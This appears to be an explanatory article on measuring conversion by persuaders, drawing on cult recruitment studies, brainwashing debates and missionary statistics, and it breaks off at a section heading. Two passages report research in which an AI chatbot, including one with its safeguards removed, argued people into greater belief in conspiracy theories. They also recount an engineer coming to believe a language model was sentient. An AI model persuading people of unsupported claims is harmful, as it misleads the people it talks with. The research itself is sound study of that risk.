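# How reliably persuasion and charismatic leadership convert people to unsupported beliefs

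## What counts as conversion, and how to measure its reliability

Persuasion is the attempt to change what people believe or do through messages rather than payment or force. Prophets, missionaries, cult leaders and political orators have all relied on it, and a few have won devoted followings for claims with little evidence. Part of the usual explanation is charisma, a leader's power to win devotion through perceived personal gifts, though that power also depends on the followers. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's *Persuasion* (2009) describes how greatly opinions about the effectiveness of persuasion have varied. In 1922, Walter Lippmann saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, but survey researchers in the 1940s and 1950s followed voters through months of presidential campaigning and found that very few changed sides.

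Suppose a gifted persuader tries to convince a hundred people of something the evidence does not support. How many come to believe it, and how many still do a year later? The answer matters for the history of religion, for politics, and lately for a dispute over whether AI could surpass the best cult leaders. It depends heavily on what counts as believing, who the hundred people are, and how many of them would have come to believe it without the persuader.

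### Believing, professing, joining and obeying

An unsupported belief is one that the evidence available to the person does not make likely, whether or not the belief is true. For example, someone who decides after a weekend of lectures that a living man is the messiah holds an unsupported belief if their only evidence was the lectures and the warmth of the hosts.

Conversion means coming to hold a belief one did not hold before. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) uses the word more narrowly, for giving up one ordered view of the world for another. Rambo (1989) points out that each religious group's norms determine what its members accept as "genuine" conversion, so two churches could report different numbers of converts from the same people.

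Holding a belief is easily confused with saying that one holds it, joining the people who hold it (affiliation), or doing what they ask. In practice, a person may do some of these without the others.

People can accept a group's beliefs without joining it. Galanter (1980), in *Psychological induction into the large-group*, tested people attending a 21-day sequence of workshops run by the Unification Church, a new religious movement whose members the press called Moonies. Those who joined accepted the church's creed no more firmly than those who stayed late into the sequence and then went home, but they had weaker personal ties outside the church.

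People can also profess a belief they don't hold. Lofland and Stark observed a small group on the American West Coast that expected the restoration of Eden by 1967, and several people who professed its doctrine seemed insincere to all the core members. Lofland and Stark therefore divided converts into "verbal" ones, whose professed belief the core members accepted but who took no active part, and "total" ones, who gave time, energy and money. The division is sensible, but it relies on believers' judgement of each other. Experimenters tried to test followers' sincerity directly only later.

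People's private beliefs can also change without a clear change in what they are willing to say publicly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), Americans talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the theory, private belief in it rose by 23 points on a 100-point scale. The share of people willing to post in favour of it rose by only about 9 percentage points, a change that was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

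People sometimes join a religion without believing in it, or at least before they believe, as with the British Mormons of the 1840s. Stark (1998), in *The Basis of Mormon Success*, writes that many of them joined expecting to emigrate to America under the church's care. Stark also thinks few were cynics, since they became models of devotion once in America. Baptism could therefore precede conviction by some years.

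People need even less belief to obey a request. In a door-to-door experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe, 10.9% of the households that opened the door gave money to an out-of-state charity, even though people consistently ranked it last of five. The donors presumably found it hard to refuse someone in person.

### The choice of denominator

The conversion rate is the number of converts divided by the number of people approached, and "approached" can be defined in many ways. In another door-to-door campaign covered by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 36.3% of households opened the door to fundraisers and 10.8% of all households gave. The same donations therefore give a success rate of 10.8% if every household counts as approached, or 29.7% if only those that opened the door count.

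The spread in rates is far wider for religious recruitment. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) recalls tracking more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979. About 10% joined, but all of them had already agreed to stay with a strange religious group. If, purely for illustration, one in fifty of the people whom members stopped in the street accepted the invitation, the rate per person approached would be 0.2%. The denominator is largest for the group Lofland and Stark observed, which aimed to convert America. In theory every American was a potential recruit, and by mid-1963, about four years after the group's first missionary arrived, they counted 21 converts.

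The conversion rate can be low among strangers and high among people who attend a course because of self-selection. People who attend, listen or stay already differ from those who don't. In the workshops Galanter studied, 71% of participants left after the first two days. The 29% who stayed already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Only 9% of the original participants joined.

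This kind of sorting can look like persuasion even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose ten people attend the first evening, and seven rate their belief at 35 out of 100 while three rate theirs at 85. The average is 50. If the seven leave, the average rises to 85.

Retention is the share of converts or members who remain after a stated period. The Spectator (1984), reviewing Barker's book on the Unification Church, reported that 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. That is a two-year retention of 40% among those who joined. Retention measures membership rather than belief, since people may keep the creed after leaving a church or lose it while staying. High turnover also misleads outsiders about a group's size. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, the chair of an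 anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. He may well have been right, since most of them would have left again.

Survivorship bias distorts the sample of persuaders, because people remember the prophets who succeeded. David Barrett, the editor of the *World Christian Encyclopedia*, told Lester (2002), in *Oh, Gods!*, that the world gains two or three new religions every day, which is roughly 700 to 1,100 a year. *The Patterns, Sources, and Implications of Rapid Church Growth* (2019) estimates more loosely that there are probably hundreds a year and that only a tiny fraction ever grow. Lester concludes that almost all of them fail.

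Scholars have focused less on successful movements than the public has. Stark noticed that nearly every case study of a new religious movement dealt with a group that had failed or soon would. But even those groups had attracted some followers before sociologists studied them. Would-be prophets who convinced nobody are missing from both the history books and the case studies, so any success rate calculated from recorded prophets will be too high.

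### The persuasion rate

Even with a well-chosen denominator, some of the apparent converts would have believed anyway. Economists handle this with the persuasion rate: of the people who received a message and were not already convinced, the share whom the message convinced. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

- T is the treatment group, for instance towns where a broadcast was on the air, and C is the control group, similar towns where it was not.
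- yT and yC are the shares of each group who show the outcome of interest, such as a vote, a donation or a belief.
- eT and eC are the shares of each group who received the message.
- y0 is the share who would show the outcome if there were no message at all.

All the shares are fractions between 0 and 1, and multiplying by 100 turns the result into a percentage. In either group, the believers are those who would have believed anyway plus a fraction f of the doubters who received the message, so y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Subtracting the control group's version of this equation from the treatment group's gives yT − yC = (eT − eC) × f × (1 − y0), and rearranging gives f.

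In an invented example, half the people in one town heard a preacher on the radio, and 24% of the town believe the message. In a similar town nobody heard it, and 20% believe. The raw difference is only 4 percentage points, but f = 100 × 0.04/0.5 × 1/0.8 = 10%. Counting people gives the same result. If the first town has 1,000 people, 500 listened. About 100 of those would have believed regardless, which leaves 400 to win over. The town has 40 more believers than it would have had without the broadcast, and 40 out of 400 is 10%.

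Researchers can rarely observe y0, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow use yC instead. This is exact when nobody in the control group got the message, as in the two towns above, and a good approximation when few did or when the effect is small. They also show how misleading a raw difference can be. If mailers raise turnout by one percentage point, but only a tenth of voters received them and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%.

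Self-selection is a problem here again, because the calculation treats listeners as a fair sample of the town. Suppose half of a town already believes, a tenth of the town tunes in, and every listener is a doubter who comes away convinced. Belief goes from 50% to 60%, and f = 100 × 0.1/0.1 × 1/0.5 = 200%, which is impossible for a share of people. In *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, Jun and Lee (2018) warn that the usual way of calculating f can give results above 100%, and that in general f is not the persuasion rate of any actual population. In the published version, they add that it often overstates the true rate.

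To address this, Jun and Lee report the range of rates consistent with the data. If we assume the sermon put nobody off, their method gives a persuasion rate for the whole population of the two towns with 24% and 20% of between 5% and 67.5%, a much wider range than the single figure of 10% suggests. The rate is 5% if the sermon would have persuaded none of the non-listeners, and 67.5% if every non-listener was a doubter whom it would have won over.

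DellaVigna and Gentzkow deliberately leave out studies that rely mainly on self-reported attitudes, so their published persuasion rates cover votes, purchases and gifts rather than beliefs. If a canvasser gets 15% of reluctant voters to the polls, that doesn't show that anyone could convince 15% of strangers that a new religious leader is the messiah.

### Shifts on a scale of belief

Experimenters more often ask people to rate their belief from 0 to 100 before and after a message and report the average change, or percentage-point shift. A few large changes can produce the same average as many small ones, so a shift of 14 points doesn't mean that 14% of people converted. In one of the experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI model with its safeguards removed argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and average belief rose by 13.6 points from 55. Everyone might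 have moved by 13.6 points, or three people in ten might have gone from 55 to 100 while the rest didn't change, which would give an average shift of 13.5.

Only the spread of individual changes can show whether an average shift came from many small movements or a few conversions. Here, 7% of participants moved by 40 points or more. Costello and colleagues interpret the result as many people deciding that the theory might have some merit. This fits political scientist Alexander Coppock's broader claim in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2019) that persuasive information moves everyone in the same direction by about the same amount. If he is right, most average shifts consist of many small movements and few conversions.

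Calculating a conversion rate from such data requires a threshold, which is awkward to choose. If everyone who crosses 50 counts as a convert, a person who moves from 49 to 51 is included but one who moves from 55 to 95 is not. The denominator also needs to be stated. Costello and colleagues recruited only people who were already uncertain, so their averages do not measure how firm sceptics respond.

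### What each kind of evidence can show

Follow-up studies of people who attended recruitment workshops, such as Barker's and Galanter's, come closest to measuring how many people in a hundred convert, because the researcher knows who attended and can find out who joined and who left. They cannot show what the same people would have done without the workshop. Missionary statistics cover far more people over far longer periods, but the church decides whom to count, and a baptism shows that someone joined, not necessarily that they believe.

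Historical cases show extremes of devotion that no experimenter could ethically try to reproduce. They can't be used to estimate a conversion rate, because of the survivorship problem described above, and converts' own explanations can be unreliable. Stark told Lester that people usually form relationships within a group before they embrace its religion. He said they are "just projecting backwards" when they later remember, sincerely, having come for the faith.

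A natural experiment uses an accident of history or geography, such as which towns could receive a station, in place of random assignment. It can isolate the effect of a real broadcast on a real population, though mostly on behaviour and seldom on belief. Controlled experiments assign the message at random and ask about belief directly, but they are weak at showing how long a belief lasts. For good ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues had the AI correct its falsehoods as soon as participants had rated their belief after the conversation, so they could not learn whether the new beliefs would have lasted even a week if left uncorrected.

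Reports from ordinary chatbot use have the opposite strengths. The conversations can run for months, and nobody steps in to correct them. But the reports start with people who were convinced. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) retells the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The case shows that this can happen, but estimating how often would require knowing how many other people talked with LaMDA at similar length and concluded it was a program.

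## How many recruits to new religious movements join and stay

Some of the most careful counts of religious recruits concern the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954. Its members believe that Jesus died before he could marry and start a God-centred family, and that a new messiah would be born in Korea between 1917 and 1930 (Barker, *The Unification Church*, 2018). Moon was born in 1920. A guest at a recruitment workshop had little evidence for any of this beyond the lectures and the members' conviction. Members worked sixteen or more hours a day without pay, had no say in where they lived, and married a spouse the church chose, demands that outsiders found hard to understand (Barker, *Living the Divine Principle*, 1978).

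### How many guests joined

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 American guests through the church's 21-day workshop sequence. At different points, he tested how attached they felt to the group, how far they accepted its creed and how strong their ties outside it were. He also compared them with long-standing members and with similar people who had no connection to the church.

His percentages represent small numbers of people. About 74 guests left after the first two days, 30 continued, and 9 of those joined. The finding that joiners believed no more firmly than people who stayed late and then went home therefore compares about 9 people with about 21. A study of groups that small could miss a fairly large difference in belief. The difference in outside ties was presumably large, since the study detected it.

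Barker's London research was bigger. Field, in *Demographic profile of members and prospective joiners of the Unification Church*, lists questionnaires from 1,621 people who applied to attend workshops, 217 who attended and 224 British members. These are separate samples, so dividing one by another does not give a conversion rate. To measure conversion, Barker tracked the thousand or more people who attended a London workshop in 1979. Sexton (1984) gives the two-year figure from Barker's book in *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, the Spectator review mentioned earlier.

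| Study | Outcome | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galanter, United States | Left after the first two days | All 104 guests | 71% |
| Galanter, United States | Joined | All 104 guests | 9% |
| Galanter, United States | Joined | The 30 or so who stayed past the first two days | About 30% |
| Barker, London | Joined | More than 1,000 guests | 10% |
| Barker, as reported by Sexton | Full-time member two years later | More than 1,000 guests | 4% |
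| Barker, as reported by Sexton | Full-time member two years later | The 100 or so who joined | 40% |

Some summaries of Barker's book put the share who joined for more than a week at 8% rather than 10%. The American and British results are still close, which is reassuring given Galanter's small sample.

Both researchers also questioned people who had nothing to do with the church, but neither had a randomised control group, such as applicants whom the church turned away by lot. The lack of one matters less than usual for joining, since hardly anyone would have moved into a Unification centre without meeting the members first, but it matters more for belief. Barker (2003), in *And the wisdom to know the difference?*, notes that the people invited to workshops already thought the church might have something worthwhile to offer, so some of the persuading had happened before the count began.

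### How soon members left

Most people who joined the British church left within two years, and Barker says they did so voluntarily. The sociologist James Beckford estimated that about three-quarters of British recruits left within a year. His figure may be higher because he counted people as recruits earlier than Barker did, and so included more of those who stayed only a few weeks.

According to *Brainwashed! Scholars of Cults Accuse Each Other of Bad Faith*, the sociologist David Bromley argued that recruits to cults in general typically leave after a few months and that hardly anyone stays longer than two years. This overstates turnover in the British Unification Church, where Barker found that about half of the roughly 300 members in the late 1970s had belonged for three years or more.

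A religious movement can lose most of its recruits quickly and still consist mainly of long-term members. Suppose a church gains 100 members every year, of whom 60 leave after one year and 40 stay for ten. Its membership eventually settles at 60 short-term and 400 long-term members. Long-term members then make up 87% of the church, although only 40% of recruits stay that long. Anyone who estimated retention from the current membership would therefore greatly overestimate it.

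The church's own publicity made this worse. Barker writes that the church was more likely to count converts than defectors and was in denial about how often people left. Its opponents also had reason to exaggerate, since a large church whose members couldn't escape seemed more threatening.

Other groups lost members on a similar scale. Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims* reports that more than 57,000 people joined the Children of God, later called The Family, over about 25 years. At the end of that period the group had about 3,000 adult members, roughly 5% of the number who had joined. Some joiners had 25 years in which to leave and others only a few months, so this isn't a retention rate in the usual sense.

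Barker found that a large majority of the first cohort of children born to Unification members had also left the movement. These children had heard its teachings from their parents for years, far more exposure than any workshop could provide.

People's reasons for leaving often had little to do with doctrine. Beckford interviewed 26 former members, mainly in Britain, who tended to blame exhaustion, poor food, rigid leaders or the gap between the leaders' lives and their own. Many had suppressed doubts for a long time and then left on impulse after a chance conversation or a bout of homesickness. The two-year figure of 4% could therefore overstate or understate lasting belief.

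### The Lofland-Stark model

Why did one guest in ten join when the other nine went home? The most influential answer came from the small West Coast group that expected the restoration of Eden by 1967. Lofland and Stark disguised its name, but it consisted of Moon's first American followers. Lofland and Stark proposed that a person had to meet seven conditions to become a fully committed convert:

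1. *Tension.* The person feels an acute and lasting gap between their life and the life they want.
2. *A religious outlook on problems.* They look for religious solutions rather than, for instance, political or psychiatric ones.
3. *Seekership.* They come to see themselves as searching for a satisfactory religion.
4. *A turning point.* They meet the group just as old commitments end, perhaps through divorce, a lost job or leaving college.
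5. *Bonds with members.* They have a friend or relative in the group, or make one.
6. *Weak outside ties.* They have few close relationships outside the group, or those relationships lose their influence.
7. *Intensive interaction.* They spend so much time with members that agreement in words becomes commitment in deeds.

Tension, a religious outlook and seekership describe people before they meet the group, and the other four conditions concern what happens around the time they meet it and afterward. Lofland and Stark compared the process to a funnel, with each condition reducing the number of possible converts. They considered each condition necessary for conversion and all seven together sufficient.

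The tension took different forms among their converts. One, whom they called Merwin, wanted a business empire rather than salvation. He went bankrupt after the city condemned a large house he had bought to turn into student lodgings. Others were unhappily married, or believed that God had given them a special mission that their churches ignored.

Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of their 21 converts, and all 15 fitted their model of conversion. All 15 had troubled lives, but that doesn't show that trouble leads to conversion unless people who didn't convert were less troubled. Lofland and Stark said that converts felt their problems more acutely and for longer than most people do, but gave no figures for the comparison.

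Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, tested that model on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chanted to a sacred scroll. Snow took part in a local group for a year and a half. The two researchers also coded 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, 330 of which had enough detail to check several of the model's conditions.

The converts reported an average of about three past problems each, but troubles are common. In a 1957 survey that Snow and Phillips cite, about 19% of American adults said they had at some time felt on the verge of a nervous breakdown. Some converts also said they discovered their problems only after they started chanting. One had thought himself "pretty cool" at the time and later decided he had been a total loser. In such cases, the tension they remembered was a result of conversion rather than its cause.

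Better comparisons give mixed results. *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) describes a study by the sociologist Max Heirich, in which Catholic Pentecostals reported high levels of tension, but so did a matched sample of other people. Galanter tested people during the workshops instead of relying on their memories, and found that they had lower well-being than matched non-members. Unhappiness may therefore make people more willing to attend a workshop, though the finding doesn't show that it determines who joins. In an earlier survey by Galanter and colleagues, *The "Moonies"*, 237 church members also scored below average on well-being and recalled greater distress before conversion. Their recollections are open to the same doubt as the Buddhist testimonies.

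The evidence for other conditions was also weak. Only 22% of the 330 Nichiren Shoshu converts had previously had a religious outlook or searched for a religion. About 72% mentioned a possible turning point, such as a divorce or a lost job, but they rarely called it one. They reserved the term for the moment when they felt at one with the movement, usually after joining. Their ties to people outside the movement often grew stronger, because it taught them to blame themselves for quarrels and to treat every acquaintance as a potential member.

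The test supported the roles of bonds with members and intensive interaction. Friends had recruited 58% of the converts and relatives another 24%, so 82% came in through someone they already knew. Because this is a share of converts, it doesn't show that friendship makes conversion more likely. For that, we would also need to know how many friends the members invited and how many refused. Stark and William Bainbridge later tried to fill this gap with Mormon missionary records. The testimonies also came from committed members whom the movement had chosen to publicise, so they exclude people who tried chanting and gave up.

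Greil and Rudy then compared ten case studies, including the original one. Bonds with members mattered in eight. Intensive interaction appeared in nine, and their table shows no evidence either way for the tenth, the Mormons. Weak outside ties and seekership each appeared in six, mostly in groups like the Unification Church that the public distrusted and that required members to change their lives completely. This makes sense because friends and parents are more likely to object to someone joining such a group than to someone taking up chanting after work. It also fits Galanter's finding about outside ties.

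The model now seems best treated as a good description of one kind of group. Breschel notes that Lofland later denied that he had meant it for wider use, although Snow and Phillips point out that in 1966 he had suggested it might apply universally.

A deeper problem is that most of these studies counted anyone who joined as a convert. Snow and Machalek (1983) call that a questionable assumption, and Greil and Rudy give reasons to agree. Active members of a UFO group had persistent doubts about its leaders' teachings, and some Hare Krishna devotees committed themselves long before they understood or accepted the ideology. The tests of the model therefore mostly explain who joins. Belief often followed, but few of the researchers measured it.

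### The case for brainwashing

According to the brainwashing thesis, some groups' techniques override a recruit's capacity to choose. Richardson cites a survey of 383 Nevadans in which 78% said they believed in brainwashing and 30% agreed that joining a religious cult required it.

The idea came from studies of Chinese communism. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed people who had been through "thought reform" programmes, and described how the programmes controlled all communication, demanded confession and replaced ordinary language with slogans. The psychologist Edgar Schein studied Americans who had been in Chinese prisons. In his account, captors first broke down a prisoner's picture of himself, then offered a new one, and finally rewarded him for keeping it.

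Moon's church did not lock anybody up, and the psychologist Margaret Singer, who interviewed nearly 300 current and former cult members, argued that it didn't need to. As Richardson summarises this position, affection and guilt can replace physical force and may even work better. This argument has some merit, because people who would be wary of a jailer are usually not wary of somebody who seems delighted to meet them.

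The strongest example was a farm near Boonville in northern California, which received young people whom members had met around San Francisco. The New York Review of Books describes a recruit called Chris, who enjoyed the warmth and the childlike freedom from making decisions. He signed up for another week and then pledged three more. Nobody told him during that time that the farm belonged to the Unification Church.

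Chris's experience has most of the features a defender of the thesis needs. The recruiters hid who they were, so he could not look up the church's reputation or ask a friend about it. He was away from anyone who might have disagreed. Each commitment was slightly larger than the one before, and by the time he learned what he had joined, his new friends were all members.

Galanter later estimated, from talking to members, that about half of the Americans who joined Moon's church in the peak years of the early 1970s were recruited deceptively. According to Sexton, 18% of American members said they had not realised they were joining the church until after they had joined.

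The anthropologist Galanti (1984) attended, under an assumed identity, a three-day workshop at Camp K, another of the church's Californian camps, and described it in *Brainwashing and the Moonies*. She did not find the brainwashing techniques she had expected, but was struck by how subtly and powerfully the members had influenced her. She was better protected than most guests because she was a trained observer and knew where she was.

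In the late 1990s the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki revived the brainwashing thesis to explain how groups keep members rather than how they recruit them, so low joining rates are not direct evidence against his version. He held that a group has brainwashed a member when it has made the prospect of leaving so painful that the member can no longer seriously consider it. The Unification Church did make leaving harder. A member of several years had typically given up a career, lost touch with old friends and married within the church, and believed that the salvation of the world depended on the church's work.

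### What low joining rates rule out

Barker tested the claim that the workshops' techniques were irresistible and irreversible, so that everyone who accepted an invitation would become a compliant follower. The claim is false, since 90% didn't join and most of those who did join left. Barker concluded that the environment alone could not explain the outcome, and that differences between individuals had to matter too.

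Defenders of the thesis can reply that 4% is a high rate for a weekend's work. Cult critics have pointed out that only about 1% of the people at Billy Graham's crusades came forward at the altar call, and those who did went back to their jobs instead of becoming full-time missionaries. The comparison is unfair to Graham, since many in a stadium audience were already Christians and none had agreed to a residential course. Still, it is remarkable that 4 in 100 guests were persuaded to give up their careers and were working full-time for a foreign messiah two years later, even if the guests were unusually willing to listen.

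A low average joining rate could also hide an overwhelming effect on a susceptible few. Suppose 1,000 guests attend a workshop and 100 join. Everyone may have had a 10% chance of joining, or 100 may have been unable to resist while the other 900 were immune. Barker's joining rate alone can't rule out the second possibility, because the count would be the same either way. Inviting the 900 back for another workshop would help to distinguish the two: about 90 would join if everyone had the same 10% chance each time, and none would if they were immune.

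Without such an experiment, the best evidence is what the joiners were like beforehand. Barker found that the people who seemed especially weak or suggestible by other measures were not the ones who joined. Sexton reports that joiners often came from happy homes but had been through a dip in happiness or confidence rather later than most young people do. Asked what their ideal in life had been when they met the church, they were unusually likely to choose the answer "something", without knowing what. Barker thought practically all of them had believed in God at some point. Together with Galanter's evidence of weak outside ties, this suggests much more clearly that joiners were available and looking for a cause than that they couldn't say no.

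Saying that the techniques overwhelm only a small minority also makes the thesis much less alarming. Singer estimated that about three-quarters of cult members had been psychologically normal, which implied that almost anyone could be recruited. If only a small minority is susceptible, the theory has to identify that minority in advance, because calling people susceptible on the grounds that they joined doesn't explain why they joined.

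Barker's definition of choice is also a weak point in her argument. She says a person chooses when they can anticipate the options and judge them by their own past experience and values. But someone who doesn't know that a farm belongs to Moon's church can't anticipate becoming a follower of Moon. So some of the 18% who learned the church's identity only after joining did not choose to join it by Barker's definition, even if they freely chose to stay at the farm. They could still choose whether to remain once they found out. Deception, itself a serious charge, explains their recruitment better than an overpowered will does.

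The British church also used less systematic methods than Boonville, and some English members regarded their American counterparts as fanatics. We can't infer from the 10% joining rate in London how many people would have joined after four weeks at Boonville. Galanter's 9% is better evidence on long courses, though his sample was small.

The Korean War seems to offer a harsher test of persuasion, since the captors controlled prisoners' food, sleep and mail. After the armistice, 21 American prisoners refused to go home, while several thousand returned. Even the 21 may not have been converted, because any who had informed on other prisoners had good reason to fear going home. Richardson adds that early research on Chinese and Korean methods found that prisoners often did what their captors wanted but rarely adopted their views, even in the short term.

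This is strong evidence against the idea that a reliable technique for changing beliefs existed in the 1950s and that cults later acquired it. It is weaker evidence about workshops, because the prisoners knew that their captors were enemies, while Chris thought he had made friends. The research behind the thesis was also thin. Lifton studied 40 people and described 11 in detail, and Schein's original sample had 15. Lifton doubted that the word "brainwashing" was useful and later objected to people using his ideas in legal attacks on cults.

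Zablocki's version is harder to settle. Most people who joined the church left within two years, so it can't have made leaving unthinkable for all of them. It may have done so for some of those who stayed, but membership figures alone can't separate them from people who stayed because they were content. Bromley called Zablocki's concept vague and ultimately untestable. That seems too harsh, because a researcher could ask members in private whether they had considered leaving and what they thought would happen if they did. People who stay only because leaving is hard would also be weak evidence of persuasion, since they might believe very little.

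### Whether the researchers were too close

Critics suspected the sociologists of sympathy with the groups they studied, and anti-cult groups called Barker a "cult apologist". The suspicion has some basis. Barker met the Unification Church through an invitation to one of its conferences, depended on it for access, and lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes how scholars argued over whether to attend conferences that the church paid for. Beckford was among those who opposed attending, and Barker defended it.

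As a precaution, Barker used public research money to pay for the study and chose whom to interview from a complete list of British members supplied by the church. Agreeing these terms took about two years. In *The scientific study of religion?*, Barker (1995) still accepts that researchers can affect the movements they study. She also admits that social scientists had sometimes withheld information about the movements for fear that others would misuse it. They became more reluctant to publish damaging truths about a group the more they felt that people were telling damaging lies about it.

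That admission should make readers cautious about such scholars' accounts of life inside the groups, including how much pressure and deception they report. It gives much less reason to doubt the joining rate. Galanter, a psychiatrist working separately in America, got almost the same result. Cult critics have used Barker's numbers themselves, arguing only that 4% is a lot. The church wanted to look successful, so it had little reason to help anyone show that nine out of ten guests turned it down.

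Supporters of the brainwashing thesis had a sampling problem too. Barker notes that they rarely studied current members and relied heavily on former members who had been through "deprogramming", in which hired specialists held people captive until they renounced the group. In one early survey of 426 former members, 70% had been deprogrammed. Studies repeatedly found that deprogrammed members condemned their old groups more harshly than those who had left on their own. Richardson suggests one reason is that deprogrammers taught their captives that they had been brainwashed, and considered the deprogramming a success when the captives agreed.

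## What missionary statistics and the growth of religions show

The workshop studies followed people who had already agreed to spend several days with a religious group. Missionaries spend much of their time on people who have made no such agreement, and some of their churches publish yearly results. These figures suggest that strangers are even harder to persuade than the workshop studies implied. They also help explain how a movement that persuades very few people can still become enormous.

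### Baptisms per missionary

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026), whose members many people call Mormons, reported 385,490 convert baptisms in 2025, a record. It had 78,596 full-time teaching missionaries at the end of the year, which works out at about 4.9 baptisms per missionary. The ratio was 3.7 in 2023 and 4.2 in 2024, based on figures in Church News' *Compare Church statistical year-end reports from 2023 to 2025* (2026).

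Baptisms per missionary can't be turned into a conversion rate, because the church does not report how many people its missionaries approached. A missionary with five baptisms might have spoken to 500 people or 5,000. The figure also partly reflects the church's advertising. RNS's *How the LDS Church is growing — and shrinking* (2026) describes heavy spending on social media advertisements that appear to come from local Christian groups and often don't name the church. One recent convert met the missionaries after clicking on a link to ask for people to come and pray with her, so unlike a random stranger, she was already looking for religious contact.

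*What Missionary Activities Lead to Baptisms?* (Poulsen, 2026) has better data on how many people missionaries teach for each baptism. It analyses a year of weekly reports by 233 missionaries, who worked in pairs at one mission in southern Brazil. In 2011 the average pair found eight people a week who took a first lesson and agreed to another, and baptised 0.22 people a week. That is about one baptism for every 37 people who agreed to a second lesson, or 2.7%. The rate among everyone the pairs approached must have been lower. Each pair taught an average of about 20 lessons a week, or roughly 90 per baptism.

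Some missionaries also seem to have been much better than others at winning converts. Of the variation in baptisms that Poulsen's statistical model explained, the identity of the missionaries accounted for 39%, the area for 18%, and their recorded activities for 16%. The 39% may overstate the role of personal persuasiveness, because a model that estimates a separate effect for each of 233 people will count some people's good luck as ability.

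### How many converts stay

Cumorah, a website about the church's growth, estimated some years ago that in most international missions only a fifth to a quarter of converts remained active. If that still held in 2025, 4.9 baptisms per missionary would mean about one convert per missionary that year who remained active. The RNS columnist, a Latter-day Saint, reported that baptisms in her own congregation had risen for two years but relatively few of the new people kept coming.

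The church's membership total hardly reflects these losses. Adding the year's converts and newly recorded children to the 2024 total gives 17,987,106 members, but the church reported 17,887,212 for the end of 2025. So only about 100,000 people, or 0.6% of the membership, came off the rolls. Deaths alone could account for most or all of that.

Surveys find far fewer Latter-day Saints than the church's records do. The records put them at about 2% of Americans, but only 0.9% of adults in the 2025 Cooperative Election Study said they were Latter-day Saints. That figure is based on 161 of about 17,000 respondents, and chance would move it by only about 0.2 percentage points, far too little to explain the gap. According to RNS, most people who leave never ask the church to remove their names from its records. The gap includes people who grew up in the church as well as converts, so it doesn't show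 how many converts stay.

Even people who call themselves members vary widely in commitment. Stark pooled American surveys from 1972 to 1994 and found 430 self-described Latter-day Saints, of whom 239 attended church weekly. Of the weekly attenders, 91% identified strongly with the church, compared with 25% of the rest.

### Hours of preaching per baptism

Jehovah's Witnesses expect ordinary members to preach, and for many years they published the total hours. Their *2023 Grand Totals* report 1,791,490,713 hours and 269,517 baptisms for the year to August 2023, or about 6,650 hours per baptism. That is more than three years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The *2019 Grand Totals* imply about 6,870 hours per baptism, so the pandemic doesn't explain the high figure.

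The Witnesses then changed how members record their preaching, as Fortune (2023) reported, and their *2024 Grand Totals* list no hours. Baptisms rose to 296,267 in 2024 and, according to the *2025 Grand Totals*, to 304,643 in 2025. Without the hours, we can't tell whether preaching had become more productive or members were doing more of it.

The 6,650 hours include teaching people who had already shown interest, as well as doorstep visits. Some of those baptised were members' own children, so converting an outsider took more hours than this average. A Latter-day Saint missionary who worked 50 hours a week would need only about 530 hours per baptism at the 2025 baptism rate. Part of that difference probably comes from how much each church requires of people before it baptises them.

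Churches may persist with such an inefficient method because preaching also strengthens the preacher's own belief. Stark suggests that missions may do more to keep Latter-day Saints committed than to win converts. Teenagers prepare for years, spend up to two years defending their religion to strangers, and would feel they were betraying their converts if they later left.

### Strangers' doorsteps and friends' homes

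The best-known comparison of recruitment methods comes from a 1980 paper by Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, who used Latter-day Saint records. As Stark later summarised it, one cold call in a thousand led to a conversion. When missionaries met someone by arrangement in the home of a Latter-day Saint friend or relative, half of the meetings led to a conversion. When a member only passed on a name, the conversion rate was 7 or 8%.

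By the time missionaries meet someone in a friend's home, Stark says, friends or relatives have often brought that person to a serious level of interest. The 50% conversion rate also leaves out everyone who turned down the invitation. If a member raises the subject with 50 friends, two agree to meet the missionaries and one joins, the rate is 50% per meeting but only 2% per friend. The figures therefore don't show that a friend's living room makes the same message 500 times more persuasive.

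Friendship still seems to matter. Stark and Bainbridge noted that the church's magazine told members to befriend people before discussing religion with them. In Brazil, Poulsen found that an extra lesson with a local member present was associated with 1.8 times as many baptisms the following week as an extra lesson without one. Approaching more strangers was not associated with any increase. Missionaries may have brought members mainly to lessons with the most promising people, though, and Poulsen had no data on the potential converts to rule this out. Referrals from members had no clear link with baptisms either, which suggests that the friends people made in the congregation mattered more than the friends they already had.

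A new movement has few members whose friends it can recruit. Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) looks at 166 early Latter-day Saints in Kirtland, Ohio, whose first contact with the church is known. About 47% had heard of it through missionaries or their materials, although some of them may have known members too. Missionary work and personal ties also worked together. In 1830 four missionaries passing through Kirtland converted a local preacher, Sidney Rigdon, who then brought in more than a hundred of his congregation. Stark puts the whole church at 280 people at the end of that year, so converting one near stranger had led to more than a third of its membership.

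### A randomised trial in the Philippines

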